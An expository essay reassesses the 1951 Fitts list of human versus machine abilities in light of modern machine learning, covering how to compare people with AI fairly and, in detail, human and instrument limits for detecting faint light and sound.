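# The 1951 Fitts List Reassessed Against Modern Machine Learning

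## What the 1951 committee listed and what it meant

The Fitts list is a set of eleven short statements from 1951 that compare the abilities of people and machines. Six name things that people appeared to do better than the machines of the time, and five name things that machines appeared to do better. The list is named after Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University who edited the report on air traffic control in which it appeared, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951). It is on page 10, after a longer discussion of which jobs to give to machines and which to leave to people. Designers call that choice function allocation, and it comes up wherever people and equipment share a task. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, date the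 whole field of research on it from these eleven statements.

### Who asked the question, and why

The Air Navigation Development Board, a US government body then developing new navigation and traffic-control equipment, paid for the work, and the National Research Council's standing Committee on Aviation Psychology sponsored it. A separate working group of ten psychologists, called "the committee" here, wrote the report. Eight worked at universities: Fitts at Ohio State, Alphonse Chapanis, W. R. Garner and J. W. Gebhard at Johns Hopkins, E. B. Newman at Harvard, W. E. Kappauf at Princeton, R. H. Henneman at Virginia and A. C. Williams Jr. at Illinois. The other two, W. F. Grether and F. C. Frick, worked in Air Force laboratories. In the summer of 1950 members visited facilities, interviewed operating staff and studied the Board's plans. At the end of August they wrote a first draft together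 in ten days. More than twenty-five outside experts offered suggestions and criticisms, and the text went through three major revisions before Fitts signed the preface in March 1951.

Fitts and his colleagues chose not to credit chapters to individuals, so it is unclear who drafted the list. Later writers often attribute it to Fitts alone, as Sharples does in *Fallibility and Brilliance*.

The committee studied air traffic control because the United States was planning to rebuild it around electronics, and the controllers' role afterwards was an open question. Kraus and Hubbard, in *From Flow Control to Air Traffic Flow Management*, describe a study group that the Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics, a volunteer standards body, set up in June 1947. The group wanted radar to track aircraft continually at the most crowded airports. A computer would take in the radar reports, flight plans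 and weather so that the system could monitor for hazards and reorder arrivals when necessary. Aviation Week (1948) reported a fifteen-year programme costing $1,112,800,000.

Jets made the problem more pressing. An airliner could circle near an airport for a long time, though wastefully, but a jet didn't carry enough fuel to do so. In 1949 D. W. Rentzel, the head of the Civil Aeronautics Administration, therefore wanted every aircraft to have a reserved landing time before it took off. Rentzel expected the project to take ten years, but Kraus and Hubbard record that it took much longer.

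The psychologists' part was to say what place people should have in such a system. Fitts and colleagues set out four possibilities:

- full automation, with people left only to build and maintain the equipment
- automation with a human monitor who takes over in emergencies
- semi-automatic control in which people perform certain critical functions
- control by people, with much better displays, computers and communication links

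The committee strongly doubted that people could monitor machines well, because people who watch quiet machinery for long stretches grow bored and inattentive. It proposed that machines should monitor people instead. The comparison of abilities was meant to help planners choose among these future arrangements. It was also meant to guide research, since the report as a whole proposes a research programme.

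### The eleven items

In slightly shortened wording, the statements on page 10, or items, run as follows.

| | Humans appear to surpass present-day machines in | Present-day machines appear to surpass humans in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detecting small amounts of visual or acoustic energy | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| 2 | Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Performing repetitive, routine tasks |
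| 3 | Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| 4 | Storing very large amounts of information for long periods, and recalling the relevant facts when they matter | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
| 5 | Reasoning inductively | Handling highly complex operations, in the sense of doing many different things at once |
| 6 | Exercising judgment | |

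Most later accounts stop at the table. De Winter and Dodou endorse an earlier complaint that people cite the report far more often than they read it. Those who don't read it miss pages 6 to 8, where the committee explains each ability. Several items mean something narrower, wider or stranger than their wording in the table suggests.

Fitts and colleagues meant detection narrowly, chiefly as the absolute threshold, the least energy that an eye or ear can register. They conceded in the same paragraph that machines could respond to energy at wavelengths humans can't see or hear.

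The committee meant more by the perception of "patterns of light or sound" than the phrase suggests. It mainly had in mind what psychologists call stimulus generalization, which is recognising an object as the same even though the light reaching the eye from it differs every time. It also included grasping abstract qualities such as triangularity and, if the display is well designed, quickly assessing a complex situation.

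The committee defined improvisation as the capacity to attempt many different solutions to the same problem. It valued this in a system where new techniques kept arriving, and as a safeguard against complete breakdown in an emergency. Inductive reasoning meant forming a new principle from a mass of observations, as scientists do. The committee made its bluntest claim about machines here, stating that "no success has been attained" in building one that could reason this way.

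### Recall and judgment

The remaining two items, long-term recall and judgment, changed most between the explanation and the list. The explanation has five headings for human strengths where the list on page 10 has six items, and it treats recall and judgment as a single ability under the fourth heading, "Judgement and Selective Recall". Fitts and colleagues call judgment "nebulous" there and attribute it largely to memory. People store a great deal, connect each new thing to what they already know, and can retrieve the appropriate piece years later. On this account, a controller shows good judgment in an unprecedented emergency by drawing on cases that are similar but not identical. The committee granted that machines had memories, but in the committee's view they were bad at the selective, long-term storage that such a problem requires.

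The list on page 10 puts recall at item 4 and judgment at item 6, with induction between them, and nothing there shows that the authors had just explained one by the other. The summary at the front of the report gives a third version, in which the human abilities are detection, perception, improvisation, long-term storage, induction and "memory". This version omits judgment and in effect lists memory twice. (It also counts six machine abilities, because it separates speed from power.) The change may be only a slip that survived three revisions by ten authors, or it may mean that they regarded judgment and memory as close enough to swap.

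Anyone testing the items needs to know what the committee meant by judgment. If judgment is mostly the retrieval of fitting cases, a machine with a large store and a good way of searching it already has most of what item 6 describes. If judgment involves more than that, the committee did not say what. It concluded that people with judgment are necessary to the degree that engineers fail to reduce the work to logical procedures laid down beforehand. Item 6 is therefore only partly a claim about the human mind, and also a claim about how much of air traffic control had been reduced to written procedures by 1951.

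### What counted as a machine

The machines in the report are dial telephone exchanges, automatic pilots, railway safety equipment, microphones, and the first electronic computers. They ran on relays, which are switches that an electric current opens and closes, and on vacuum tubes, glass devices that amplify or switch a current. The committee listed tubes burning out, relays needing replacement, and wires deteriorating among the ways such equipment fails. De Winter and Dodou point out that there were few computers in 1951 and that one of the report's drawings for the list shows a vacuum tube.

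The source of a machine's behaviour mattered more than its parts. Fitts and colleagues wrote that a machine was only as flexible as its builder had made it, and that it would try as many kinds of solution "as its designer planned for". Similarly, they said a computer could work through all the deductions from a set of postulates, but somebody had to build the postulates in. At least three of the six human advantages depend on this premise. A machine that can do only what its designer foresaw cannot improvise, cannot form a principle that its designer did not already have, and has no basis for deciding a case that its procedure does not cover.

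A learned system violates the premise because its behaviour comes mainly from training on data, not from rules its designer wrote. The idea of such a system is nearly as old as the list. By the end of the 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was describing in *Rosenblatt Research Trends* the attempt to build a system that would "learn to perceive". It would see squares and circles and conclude without help that there were two kinds of shape. The main difficulty he named was "perceptual generalization", which is very nearly the ability the committee had credited to people under item 2.

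Most current learned systems use deep learning, in which engineers adjust the strengths of the connections in a many-layered network of simple units, step by step, to reduce its error on examples. A language model is a deep network that its developers first train to predict text and then, usually, train further to follow instructions and solve problems. An agent is a model that repeatedly acts, receives the result and chooses its next action. People still design all of these systems by choosing the network, the data and the measure of error, but they do not write out in advance what the system will do with a particular photograph or question. De Winter and Dodou even describe machine learning as introducing inductive reasoning into computers, a definition that would by itself put item 5 in doubt.

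### How sure the committee was

None of this counts much against Fitts and colleagues, because they hedged their claims. The headings on page 10 use the phrases "appear to surpass" and "present-day machines". The discussion of human strengths opens with the warning that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do". A page earlier, they say that some of their answers about human capacity rest on fairly complete information and others are "little better than informed opinions", and that they have tried to show which are which.

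The committee supported its claims about human strengths only in part. For the senses, it could point to many measurements, and it referred the reader to a handbook of human-engineering data from Tufts College, the only work cited in the whole discussion of human strengths. For flexibility, it mentioned experiments on problem-solving without naming any, and admitted that psychologists did not yet fully understand the ability. For judgment, it offered a description and no experiments. The evidence is therefore strongest at the top of the human column and weakens further down, although the table gives every item the same weight. The committee also closed the discussion by calling these things that psychologists could say "with confidence", which fits poorly with its earlier caution, though the next sentence calls them a starting point.

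The committee wanted better evidence. The first objective of its proposed research programme was to determine the relative abilities of people and machines in air traffic control, because few rules existed for deciding between them. It made one forecast, that people would have intensive duties in air traffic control "for a good many years to come". Sixty years later, De Winter and Dodou judged that forecast sound. They read the list as general statements about how work would come to be divided, and blamed later engineers for accepting it without question.

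### Fitts's second thoughts, and the list's long use

Fitts came to think less of the list than many of its users did. In a 1962 article, which de Winter and Dodou quote, Fitts wrote of having fallen into the trap of trying to make a list and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". Fitts reasoned that if psychologists understand how a person performs a function, they have a mathematical model of it, and an engineer with that model should be able to build a device that performs the function as well or better. The lack of such a machine shows only that psychologists do not yet understand the function. On that view, the six human items recorded what psychology could not explain in 1951 and were not necessarily permanent. Fitts did not discuss the possibility, later realized by learned systems, that a machine could perform a function without anyone having a model of how people do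 it.

The retraction had little effect. In 1970 the list acquired the nickname MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at", and de Winter and Dodou found that researchers were still citing it every year six decades after it appeared. They also report a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions in which the list and its variants remained the most widely used technique of function allocation. They attribute this to the list being simple, broad and easy to understand, while later methods tend to be complicated and to fit only special cases. Although they defend the list, they allow that some of its eleven items may no longer hold.

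De Winter and Hancock (2015), in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, asked 249 engineering students and, through an online service, 2,948 people in 103 countries whether humans surpass machines or the reverse on each of the eleven statements. Respondents favoured machines on detection, perception and long-term memory, where the 1951 list had favoured humans. The surveys measured opinion and did not test performance. De Winter and Hancock add that, on a closer reading of the 1951 text, some of the apparent disagreement disappears because the committee had anticipated it. The concession about wavelengths is a likely example.

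The list is still in use. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025), a paper on AI tools for designers, describes it as perhaps the earliest and best-known attempt to divide responsibilities between humans and machines, and as pervasive despite substantial criticism. *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025) applied it to robotics in an experiment on how a person and a robot should divide control of position and force in a shared physical task.

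## How to tell whether a machine surpasses a person

A claim that a machine surpasses a person rests on a test of particular people and machines under particular conditions. To make a fair comparison, a researcher has to define the ability, choose a test of it, choose the people, give both sides equivalent time, tools and instructions, and then check that the result holds on material unlike the machine's training data. The committee had done little of this for most of its human items, and many researchers who compare AI with people today also skip some of these steps.

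### Defining the ability and choosing the test

AI researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. How well a score reflects an ability depends on construct validity, the psychologists' term for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks from the main research conferences of 2018 to 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one. Of the benchmarks, 61% measured a combination of several abilities.

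A single item on the Fitts list can cover several abilities. The committee grouped several under the perception of patterns, for instance, and a machine could surpass people at one of them but not at another. Bean and colleagues advise testers to measure such abilities separately.

The choice of questions also limits what a benchmark score can show. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, a mathematics competition that students take without calculators. Its writers pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, so it is hard to infer from a score how well a model would do work such as air traffic control.

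### Choosing the people

A human baseline is the measured performance of specified people on the same test the machine is given. Many evaluations lack one. Bean and colleagues found a comparison with people in 32.4% of the articles they reviewed. Only 16% of the articles included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so in most cases a reader can't tell whether a gap between two scores is more than chance. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same articles agreed only moderately.

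In *HumanVQA* (2026), Kang, Wang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced benchmarks for visual question answering, in which a system receives an image and a question about it. Fifty-two had no human baseline, 28 gave a human score without the number of people behind it, and only 21 gave both. Kang and colleagues note that the missing details show poor documentation and not necessarily poor experiments, but a reader cannot tell the two apart. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, now asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, and how the human test differed from the machine's. Developers who have no human baseline must explain why.

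Suppose a large group of people and one machine take the same test, and the machine answers 80% of the questions correctly. Whether the machine surpasses a person depends largely on which people in the group it is compared with.

| Human baseline | Human score | Result for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| The average person | 60% | Ahead by 20 points |
| A majority vote of the group | 90% | Behind by 10 points |
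| The best person | 95% | Behind by 15 points |

Someone could truthfully cite the first row as evidence that machines have surpassed people, or the last row as evidence that they have not.

People who average 60% can reach 90% by voting, because their individual mistakes tend to cancel out. For example, if every question has two possible answers and each person has an independent 60% chance of being right, a majority of about forty people will be right on about 90% of the questions. Real groups gain less than this, since people tend to get the same hard questions wrong. The vote also sets forty people's work against one run of the machine, so a fair tester would at least let the machine answer several times and take its majority too. The top scorer in a large group has probably had some luck, and should answer a fresh set of questions before anyone treats 95% as that person's true level.

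Whether a machine surpasses a person can depend on which person it is compared with. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), 46 people each played 100 rounds of a game that required them to gather evidence and draw a conclusion from it. Guessing would have succeeded 25% of the time. Individual success rates ranged from about 37% to 77%, and the best language models scored within that range, so they did better than some participants but not others.

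The committee wrote only "humans", without specifying which people. For a general baseline, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because real-world tasks draw on knowledge that people usually acquire by adulthood and through schooling. This baseline suits perception and improvisation, which the committee credited to people in general, but it suits judgment less well. The committee's example of judgment was a controller in an unprecedented emergency, and a representative sample of adults could not direct air traffic even on an ordinary day. For abilities of that kind, the relevant comparison is with people trained for the work.

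### Time, tools and instructions

Kang and colleagues also measured how much test conditions can change the human score. They took 960 image-question pairs from ten benchmarks, reduced each question to two possible answers, and tested 100 people online and 20 in person. People saw the image either for 80 milliseconds, which is long enough to catch the gist of a scene but usually too short for the eyes to move, or for as long as they liked. They read the question either before or after seeing the image.

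Online participants scored 66.9% when they had a glimpse and saw the question afterwards, and 81.0% when they had the question first and unlimited time. Twenty models answered the same questions. Thirteen of them beat people under the first set of conditions and only six under the second. (Many of the twenty were small or several years old, so these counts say little about the best current systems.)

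Kang and colleagues recommend the second set as the standard because it is closest to how researchers test models. They also want people and models to have the same questions, answer options and scoring. Changing only the answer format, by restoring the original two to five options on a subset of the questions, lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* adds that people and models should have the same worked examples and access to outside tools.

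Even with the question shown first and unlimited time, people scored only 60.6% on V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, where guessing would have given 50%. The benchmark's creators had reported a human score of 98.95%, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different formats and sets of questions. Kang and colleagues suspect that people could not make out the details on a screen of fixed size. They advise testers either to let people zoom in or to label the human score as limited by the display.

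### Performance and competence

As the V\* result illustrates, a system may fail because it lacks an ability or only because something prevents it from using that ability. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, addresses this problem with the distinction between competence and performance, which Noam Chomsky introduced into linguistics. Competence is what a system knows, the internal rules and states that explain a capacity. Performance is what the system does when asked to use that knowledge. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb.

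Psychologists who study infants and animals distinguish what a subject knows from what its behavior shows. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but when researchers showed them puppet shows, they stared longer at objects that floated without support than at objects that rested on something. This suggests that they drop toys because of poor motor control. Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

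Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" if it accounts for such obstacles on both sides, and describes three ways to do this, each with a case where it changed how a result was interpreted.

One way to compare a machine with a person is to give the machine human limits. Researchers can make an image-recognition network mislabel a picture with changes too small for people to see, and some took this as proof that machines see in a wholly different way. Elsayed and colleagues repeated the attack on several networks after placing a model of the human retina in front of them. To make these networks call a cat a dog, the changes had to add features that looked doglike to people too, and people who saw the picture briefly also took it for a dog.

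Researchers can also compare people with machines by giving people a machine's limits. Some networks have to choose from a fixed list of labels, which makes it less absurd that they label a meaningless-looking pattern of bars "crossword puzzle". When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from such lists, the people agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

A fair comparison sometimes requires different test materials for people and machines. In one study, people's ability to recognise an object from a cropped patch of a photograph dropped suddenly below a certain patch size, while the accuracy of neural networks declined gradually. However, the researchers had chosen the patches based on people's results. When Funke and colleagues chose patches based on the networks' results, the networks showed the same sudden drop.

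Some gaps between people and machines remain even when the comparison is fair. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks, a kind of deep network common in image recognition, to judge whether two abstract shapes were the same. All nine performed at or near chance on a task that people find trivial. Neither sharper human eyesight nor a restricted list of answers could explain the gap, and Firestone considers it a deep one. Kim and colleagues tested only one family of networks, though, so their result is weak evidence about learned systems of other designs.

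Firestone asks whether machines process information as people do. The Fitts list concerns which of them performs better, so the test should keep some limits on performance. A controller who loses track of an aircraft because of tiredness has still failed at the task, regardless of what the controller knows. A reasonable rule is to remove obstacles that exist only because of the test, such as a screen too small for the image, and to keep those that people or machines would also face at work.

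### Outside the training conditions

High scores can also mislead, because a machine may have found a shortcut that works only on the test. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a well-known finding that image classifiers are much more likely to recognise a cow on grass than on a beach. A test of farm photographs would not reveal this. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system trained on and the cases it meets in use, and even mild shifts can lower scores sharply.

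A machine may also have been trained on the test questions. Bean and colleagues warn that benchmarks built from old exams or earlier benchmarks are more likely to overlap with a model's training data, and 38% of those they reviewed reused material this way. Writing new questions helps, as does asking each question in several wordings, since small changes in phrasing can alter a language model's answer.

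Testing a machine on cases unlike its training data matters especially for the Fitts list. The committee argued that machines were limited because they could do only what their designers had planned for. A learned system that succeeds only on cases resembling its training data has a similar limit, even though nobody wrote its rules.

### Opinion and measurement

Asking people what they think is much quicker. In de Winter and Hancock's 2015 survey, respondents put machines ahead on detection, perception and long-term memory, reversing the 1951 list. De Winter and Hancock report no such reversal for improvisation, induction or judgment.

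Adding respondents to such a survey makes the estimate of opinion more precise, but the survey still doesn't measure ability. The results from the 153 people who took the various versions of Kang and colleagues' test are better evidence of how well people see than thousands of votes would be. The survey respondents also judged short statements, which they may well have interpreted differently from the committee. Someone asked about storing large amounts of information may well have thought of a hard disk, while the committee was thinking of a person who recalls the right fact years later.

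### Objections to comparing at all

Some critics of the list object to comparing people with machines at all. Jordan, whose 1963 criticism de Winter and Dodou discuss, accepted that the facts in every version of the list were correct but objected to what follows from them. To compare a person with a machine, one has to describe the person's work in terms that also apply to machines. An engineer can build a machine from an exact description of that kind, as Fitts had already argued in 1962. A machine can therefore take over any function that allows a proper comparison, and people keep only the functions that nobody has managed to describe. James Reason made the same point in 1987, calling it a simple paradox that had destroyed the list's credibility.

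De Winter and Dodou reply that the paradox is fallacious because the committee credited people with exactly those abilities it could not describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning. The foreword to the 1951 report also warned against relying only on a "machine" model of human behaviour. This clears the committee of the charge of treating people as machines, but it means conceding most of what Jordan and Reason claimed. If the human column consists of abilities without a mechanical description, it will shrink as researchers find mechanical descriptions for them.

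The paradox confuses describing a task with describing how people do it. Testers need only the first, an exact account of the task and of what counts as success. Anyone can score people and machines at recognising faces without a theory of face recognition. Engineers don't need one to train a system either, but they have to test each ability to find out whether the training succeeded.

Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study automation and safety, raised a different objection in 2002, rejecting the "false idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses". They argued that designers who use the list fall for a "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over one part of a job while the rest stays the same. Dekker later argued that exploiting a computer's strength creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. Dekker and Woods wanted designers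 to stop asking who does what and work on making automation a good "team player".

In the 1951 report, the committee warned that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill at flying by hand, so the machine can change the human ability it is being compared with. De Winter and Dodou accept that theories of teamwork are useful, but object that they are hard to test against data and give no explicit answer on whether to automate a function. They also cite Lintern, who thought that anyone who gave up on dividing tasks between people and machines could not expect engineers to listen.

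Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. A test of separate abilities can show whether a controller or a computer recognises more patterns, but a designer can't use it to predict how the two will work together. Dekker and Woods are right that the result is not permanent. A verdict on an item must be dated and limited to particular people and systems, as the committee did with the phrase "present-day machines".

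### The three verdicts

Each human item gets one of three verdicts, or more than one if its parts come apart.

"Overtaken" means that machines beat the relevant people on the ability as the committee described it, under fair conditions. The test must therefore match the explanation on pages 6 to 8 of the 1951 report as well as the short wording on page 10. The researchers must state who the people were and how many took part. The machine's lead must be too large to be due to chance and must hold on unfamiliar material. One specialised machine is enough for an ability as narrow as detecting faint light. Improvisation requires more than a set of machines that each solve one foreseen problem, because the committee already had those in 1951.

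"Still holds" means that people remain better than machines, and it needs evidence of the same quality as a claim that a machine surpasses people. A machine's failure counts only if the machine is recent and the test did not handicap it. Neither a tie nor the lack of a good test shows that people are ahead. De Winter and Dodou acknowledge that the list does not allow for ties.

"Badly posed" means that the item joins several abilities, or names something that no performance test can settle. Disagreement over a definition is not enough to make an item badly posed, since nearly half of the definitions that Bean and colleagues examined would then fail. A better test is to compare people and machines under each reasonable definition. If the same side wins every time, the vagueness does not affect the result. An item is badly posed if the winner changes with the definition, or if nobody can say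 what result would count against the claim.

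## Detecting faint light and sound

In Item 1, Fitts and colleagues credited people with the ability to detect small amounts of visual or acoustic energy. They wrote that the eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night, and a black wire one-sixteenth of an inch thick from a quarter of a mile against a clear sky. The ear, they wrote, can almost detect the random collisions of air molecules, and at low energies it was far more efficient than any microphone of the time. They again qualified the claim, writing that human senses "often" surpass instruments.

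The match is a fair example of an absolute threshold, but the wire is not, because plenty of light reaches the observer's eye. From a quarter of a mile, the wire covers less than one second of arc (1/3,600 of a degree), much narrower than any light receptor in the eye. The observer detects it as a slight dimming along a line in a bright sky, which is hard to tell from the ordinary variation in the scene.

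Detection has two parts. The first is sensing, in which energy produces a response in a sense organ or an instrument. The second is deciding whether that response came from a signal or from noise, the random activity present even without a signal. A machine could be better than people at one part and worse at the other.

### How little light a person can see

The committee could draw on a well-known 1942 measurement of the eye. Hecht, Shlaer and Pirenne sat in the dark, looked at flashes averaging 50 to 400 photons (the indivisible units of light), and reported whether they had seen each one. In *Testing the limits of human vision with quantum states of light*, Holmes, Victora and colleagues (2018) describe how the three used these reports to estimate how many photons the eye needs. Most photons that enter the eye never trigger a receptor, and the number that do varies randomly from flash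 to flash.

Suppose a person sees a flash whenever six or more photons register. The person will see about 8% of flashes that deliver three photons on average, about 55% at an average of six, and about 98% at twelve. The threshold determines how steeply this percentage rises with brightness, so the experimenters could estimate their own thresholds from how quickly their success rose. They got five to seven photons. Since each flash fell on about 500 rods, the receptors that work in dim light, probably no rod caught more than one photon. A single rod must therefore respond to a single photon. The randomness of the light also accounted for nearly all the variation in whether an observer saw a flash, a finding that *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes* describes as less widely appreciated.

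The estimate of five to seven photons is probably too high. People who have to answer "yes" or "no" may say "no" to a faint impression because they do not want to report a flash that was not there. When later experimenters asked for a visibility rating from 0 to 6 instead, they found lower thresholds, perhaps as low as one photon for some observers.

Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016) tested this directly in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, using a light source that produces photons in pairs. A laser pulse passing through a crystal occasionally creates a pair. A camera detects one of the two photons, so the experimenters know that the other has gone towards the subject's eye.

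The subjects were three men in their twenties. Each sat in a light-proof chamber for 35 to 40 minutes while his eyes adapted, and held his head still with a bite bar. Each trial had two one-millisecond intervals, about 0.8 seconds apart and marked by sounds. Only one could contain a photon from the source. The subject had to choose an interval and rate his confidence from 1 to 3. This forced choice avoids the problem of subjects being reluctant to say "yes", because every answer names an interval.

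The subjects completed 30,767 trials, of which 2,420 passed the test for a single photon. They chose correctly on 51.6% of those 2,420 trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The P value was 0.0545, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. On the trials where they were most confident, they chose correctly 60% of the time, with a P value of 0.001.

The experiment could only have produced a score close to 50%. Tinsley and colleagues estimate that only about 6% of the selected photons generated a signal in the retina, so even a subject who noticed every such signal and guessed on the other trials would have scored 53%. Because the possible effect is so small, a very small error could create or hide it. On trials in which the camera detected nothing and almost no photons reached the eye, the subjects scored 50.5%.

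Kilpeläinen, Westö and colleagues (2024), in *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding*, doubt the result. They gave five people two tasks, detecting a dim flash in darkness and judging which of two dim flashes was brighter. If the signal from every photon reached the brain, the first task would always be easier. If the retina discards very small responses, the signals from single photons are lost, but flashes above the cut-off remain easy to compare, so the second task can be easier. All five people did better at the second task. In separate recordings, the primate retinal cells that signal increases in light also did better at the second task.

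In the model that best fitted those cells, a signal gets through only if at least two photons register close together in time within a pool of about 2,000 rods. The retina loses little this way, because it discards noise along with the lone photons. Kilpeläinen and colleagues also say they repeated the single-photon experiment with more trials and found performance no better than chance, though they had not yet published the details.

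Whether people can see a single photon is still an open question. Holmes and colleagues thought it likely, but wanted a much larger experiment with as many trials without a photon as with one. *Introduction to Quantum Ophthalmology* (2026) still treats the 2016 finding as established. *One photon in a sea of darkness* (Vanderleek, 2025) reports that physicists at Leiden were running their own tests in 2025. The dispute makes little difference to the Fitts list, because either way the human threshold is between one photon and about a dozen.

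### Instruments that count photons

Machines could already register single photons in 1951. The first to do so was the photomultiplier, which was invented more than eighty years before 2013, according to Polyakov's *Photomultiplier tubes* (2013). A photon knocks an electron out of a coated surface. An electric field pulls the electron into a metal plate, where it knocks out several more, and the process repeats from plate to plate until there are enough electrons to measure. The first commercially successful model, which had nine of these plates, appeared in June 1941, according to lampes-et-tubes.info's *RCA 931 9-Stage Photomultiplier*.

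The coating in that tube released an electron for at most about one photon in ten, and it reached that peak with violet light, to which the eye is not very sensitive. It also released some electrons in complete darkness. Estimates of the eye's efficiency vary widely. Holmes and colleagues estimate that the eye loses 90 to 97% of photons, leaving 3 to 10%, while *Quantum detector tomography applied to the human visual system* (2022) gives an efficiency of 10 to 40% from the front of the eye to a signal in the retina. On these figures, neither the eye nor the tube was clearly better.

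The image orthicon, a television camera tube of the period, was also about as sensitive as the eye, according to International Projectionist (1947), a trade magazine for cinema projectionists. The magazine reasoned that random fluctuation in the light limits any well-designed device, so tubes, film and eyes can be compared by a single number, the share of the light that each uses. The committee's claim about vision was therefore doubtful when it was written. A person was still much easier to deploy than a photomultiplier and could search the whole sky, but the item concerns the least detectable energy, and by that measure the eye at best matched the instruments.

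The eye is now far behind the best light detectors, which use a superconducting nanowire, an extremely thin wire that carries current without resistance when cold enough. A photon landing on the wire destroys the superconductivity at one spot, the loss spreads across the wire, and the voltage jumps. The spot then cools and the wire resets. *Roadmap on Nanoscale Superconductivity for Quantum Technologies* (Charaev and Sidorova, 2026) lists a record detection rate of 98% of incoming photons and a record low false-count rate of six per million seconds, or about one every 46 hours.

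The 98% was for infrared light, which people cannot see. A fairer comparison is with the green-light detector in *Superconducting nanowire single photon detector at 532 nm* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2016), which works close to the wavelength at which rods are most sensitive. It registered 75% of the photons sent to it and gave less than one false count every ten seconds. The researchers connected it to a telescope 60 centimetres across, fired a laser at a satellite about 3,000 kilometres away, and used the returning photons to measure the distance to within about 8 millimetres.

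These detectors need extreme cold. Li and colleagues ran theirs at 2.1 kelvin, about −271 °C. *Detecting single infrared photons toward optimal system detection efficiency* (2020) describes a detector that reached 98% efficiency at 0.8 kelvin and still reached 95% at 2.1 kelvin, which takes a simpler refrigerator. Charaev and Sidorova also mention preliminary evidence of operation at up to 25 kelvin.

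Building large arrays is a harder problem. The detector in *High-efficiency, high-count-rate 2D superconducting nanowire single-photon detector array* (2025) has 64 pixels in an eight-by-eight grid, with an efficiency of 65% and 20 false counts a second in each pixel. Larger arrays need more cables, which carry heat into the refrigerator. The eye, by comparison, has millions of rods and works at body temperature. Individual detectors are improving, however. In *Reaching the intrinsic performance limits of superconducting nanowire single-photon detectors*, Parzuchowski, Mueller and colleagues (2026) placed current-carrying strips on either side of the wire to spread its current evenly. This cut false counts by ten orders of magnitude and worked on wires up to a tenth of a millimetre wide.

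None of this progress came from machine learning. Physicists and engineers designed the materials, wires and refrigerators, and the detectors do not learn. A committee revising the list could have removed the visual half of item 1 on the basis of this progress alone.

### The ear and the microphone

The committee had a stronger case for hearing, although it gave no measurements of microphones. Zero on the usual decibel scale is a pressure of 20 micropascals, roughly the faintest 1,000-hertz tone that a young person with good hearing can detect in a silent room. Engineers rate a microphone by its self-noise, the level of outside sound that would produce the same output as the microphone's own random electrical and thermal activity. Phone microphones have a self-noise of around 30 decibels. Good studio microphones are nearer 10, and a few made for laboratory measurement reach about zero.

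Those numbers, which put the ear level with the best microphones and ahead of the rest, understate how well a microphone can detect a tone. Self-noise is a total for the whole audible range, but someone listening for a tone hears mainly the noise at frequencies close to it. A machine can do the same with a filter. If the noise is spread evenly over 20,000 hertz, a filter 100 hertz wide lets through one part in 200, which is 23 decibels less. The studio microphone's self-noise then falls from 10 decibels to −13, well below a tone at the threshold of hearing. This calculation is rough because real microphone noise is not spread evenly, and it assumes that the machine knows which frequency to listen for.

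On this reasoning, the 1951 claim was probably true of a microphone connected directly to an amplifier. It was less certain for a microphone followed by a narrow filter, which engineers could also build at the time. The ear's advantage came partly from how it separates a sound from noise, which is part of deciding whether a sound is present.

### Telling a signal from noise

Psychologists study such decisions with signal detection theory, which they adapted from radar engineering in the years after the 1951 report. Suppose the evidence on each trial is one number, such as the voltage from a detector or the amount of activity in a nerve. With only noise, the number varies around some average. A signal raises the average, but the ranges with and without a signal overlap, so the observer chooses a cut-off and reports a signal whenever the number is above it. A report is a hit if the signal was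 there and a false alarm if it was not. Lowering the cut-off increases both hits and false alarms.

A hit rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate. The theory combines them into d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the two averages in units of the noise's standard deviation:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, the number of standard deviations above the average below which that proportion of cases falls. An observer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has z(0.84) ≈ 0.99 and z(0.16) ≈ −0.99, so d′ is about 2.0. An observer who cannot tell signal from noise at all has equal rates and a d′ of zero. (The formula assumes that both sets of numbers follow bell curves of the same width.)

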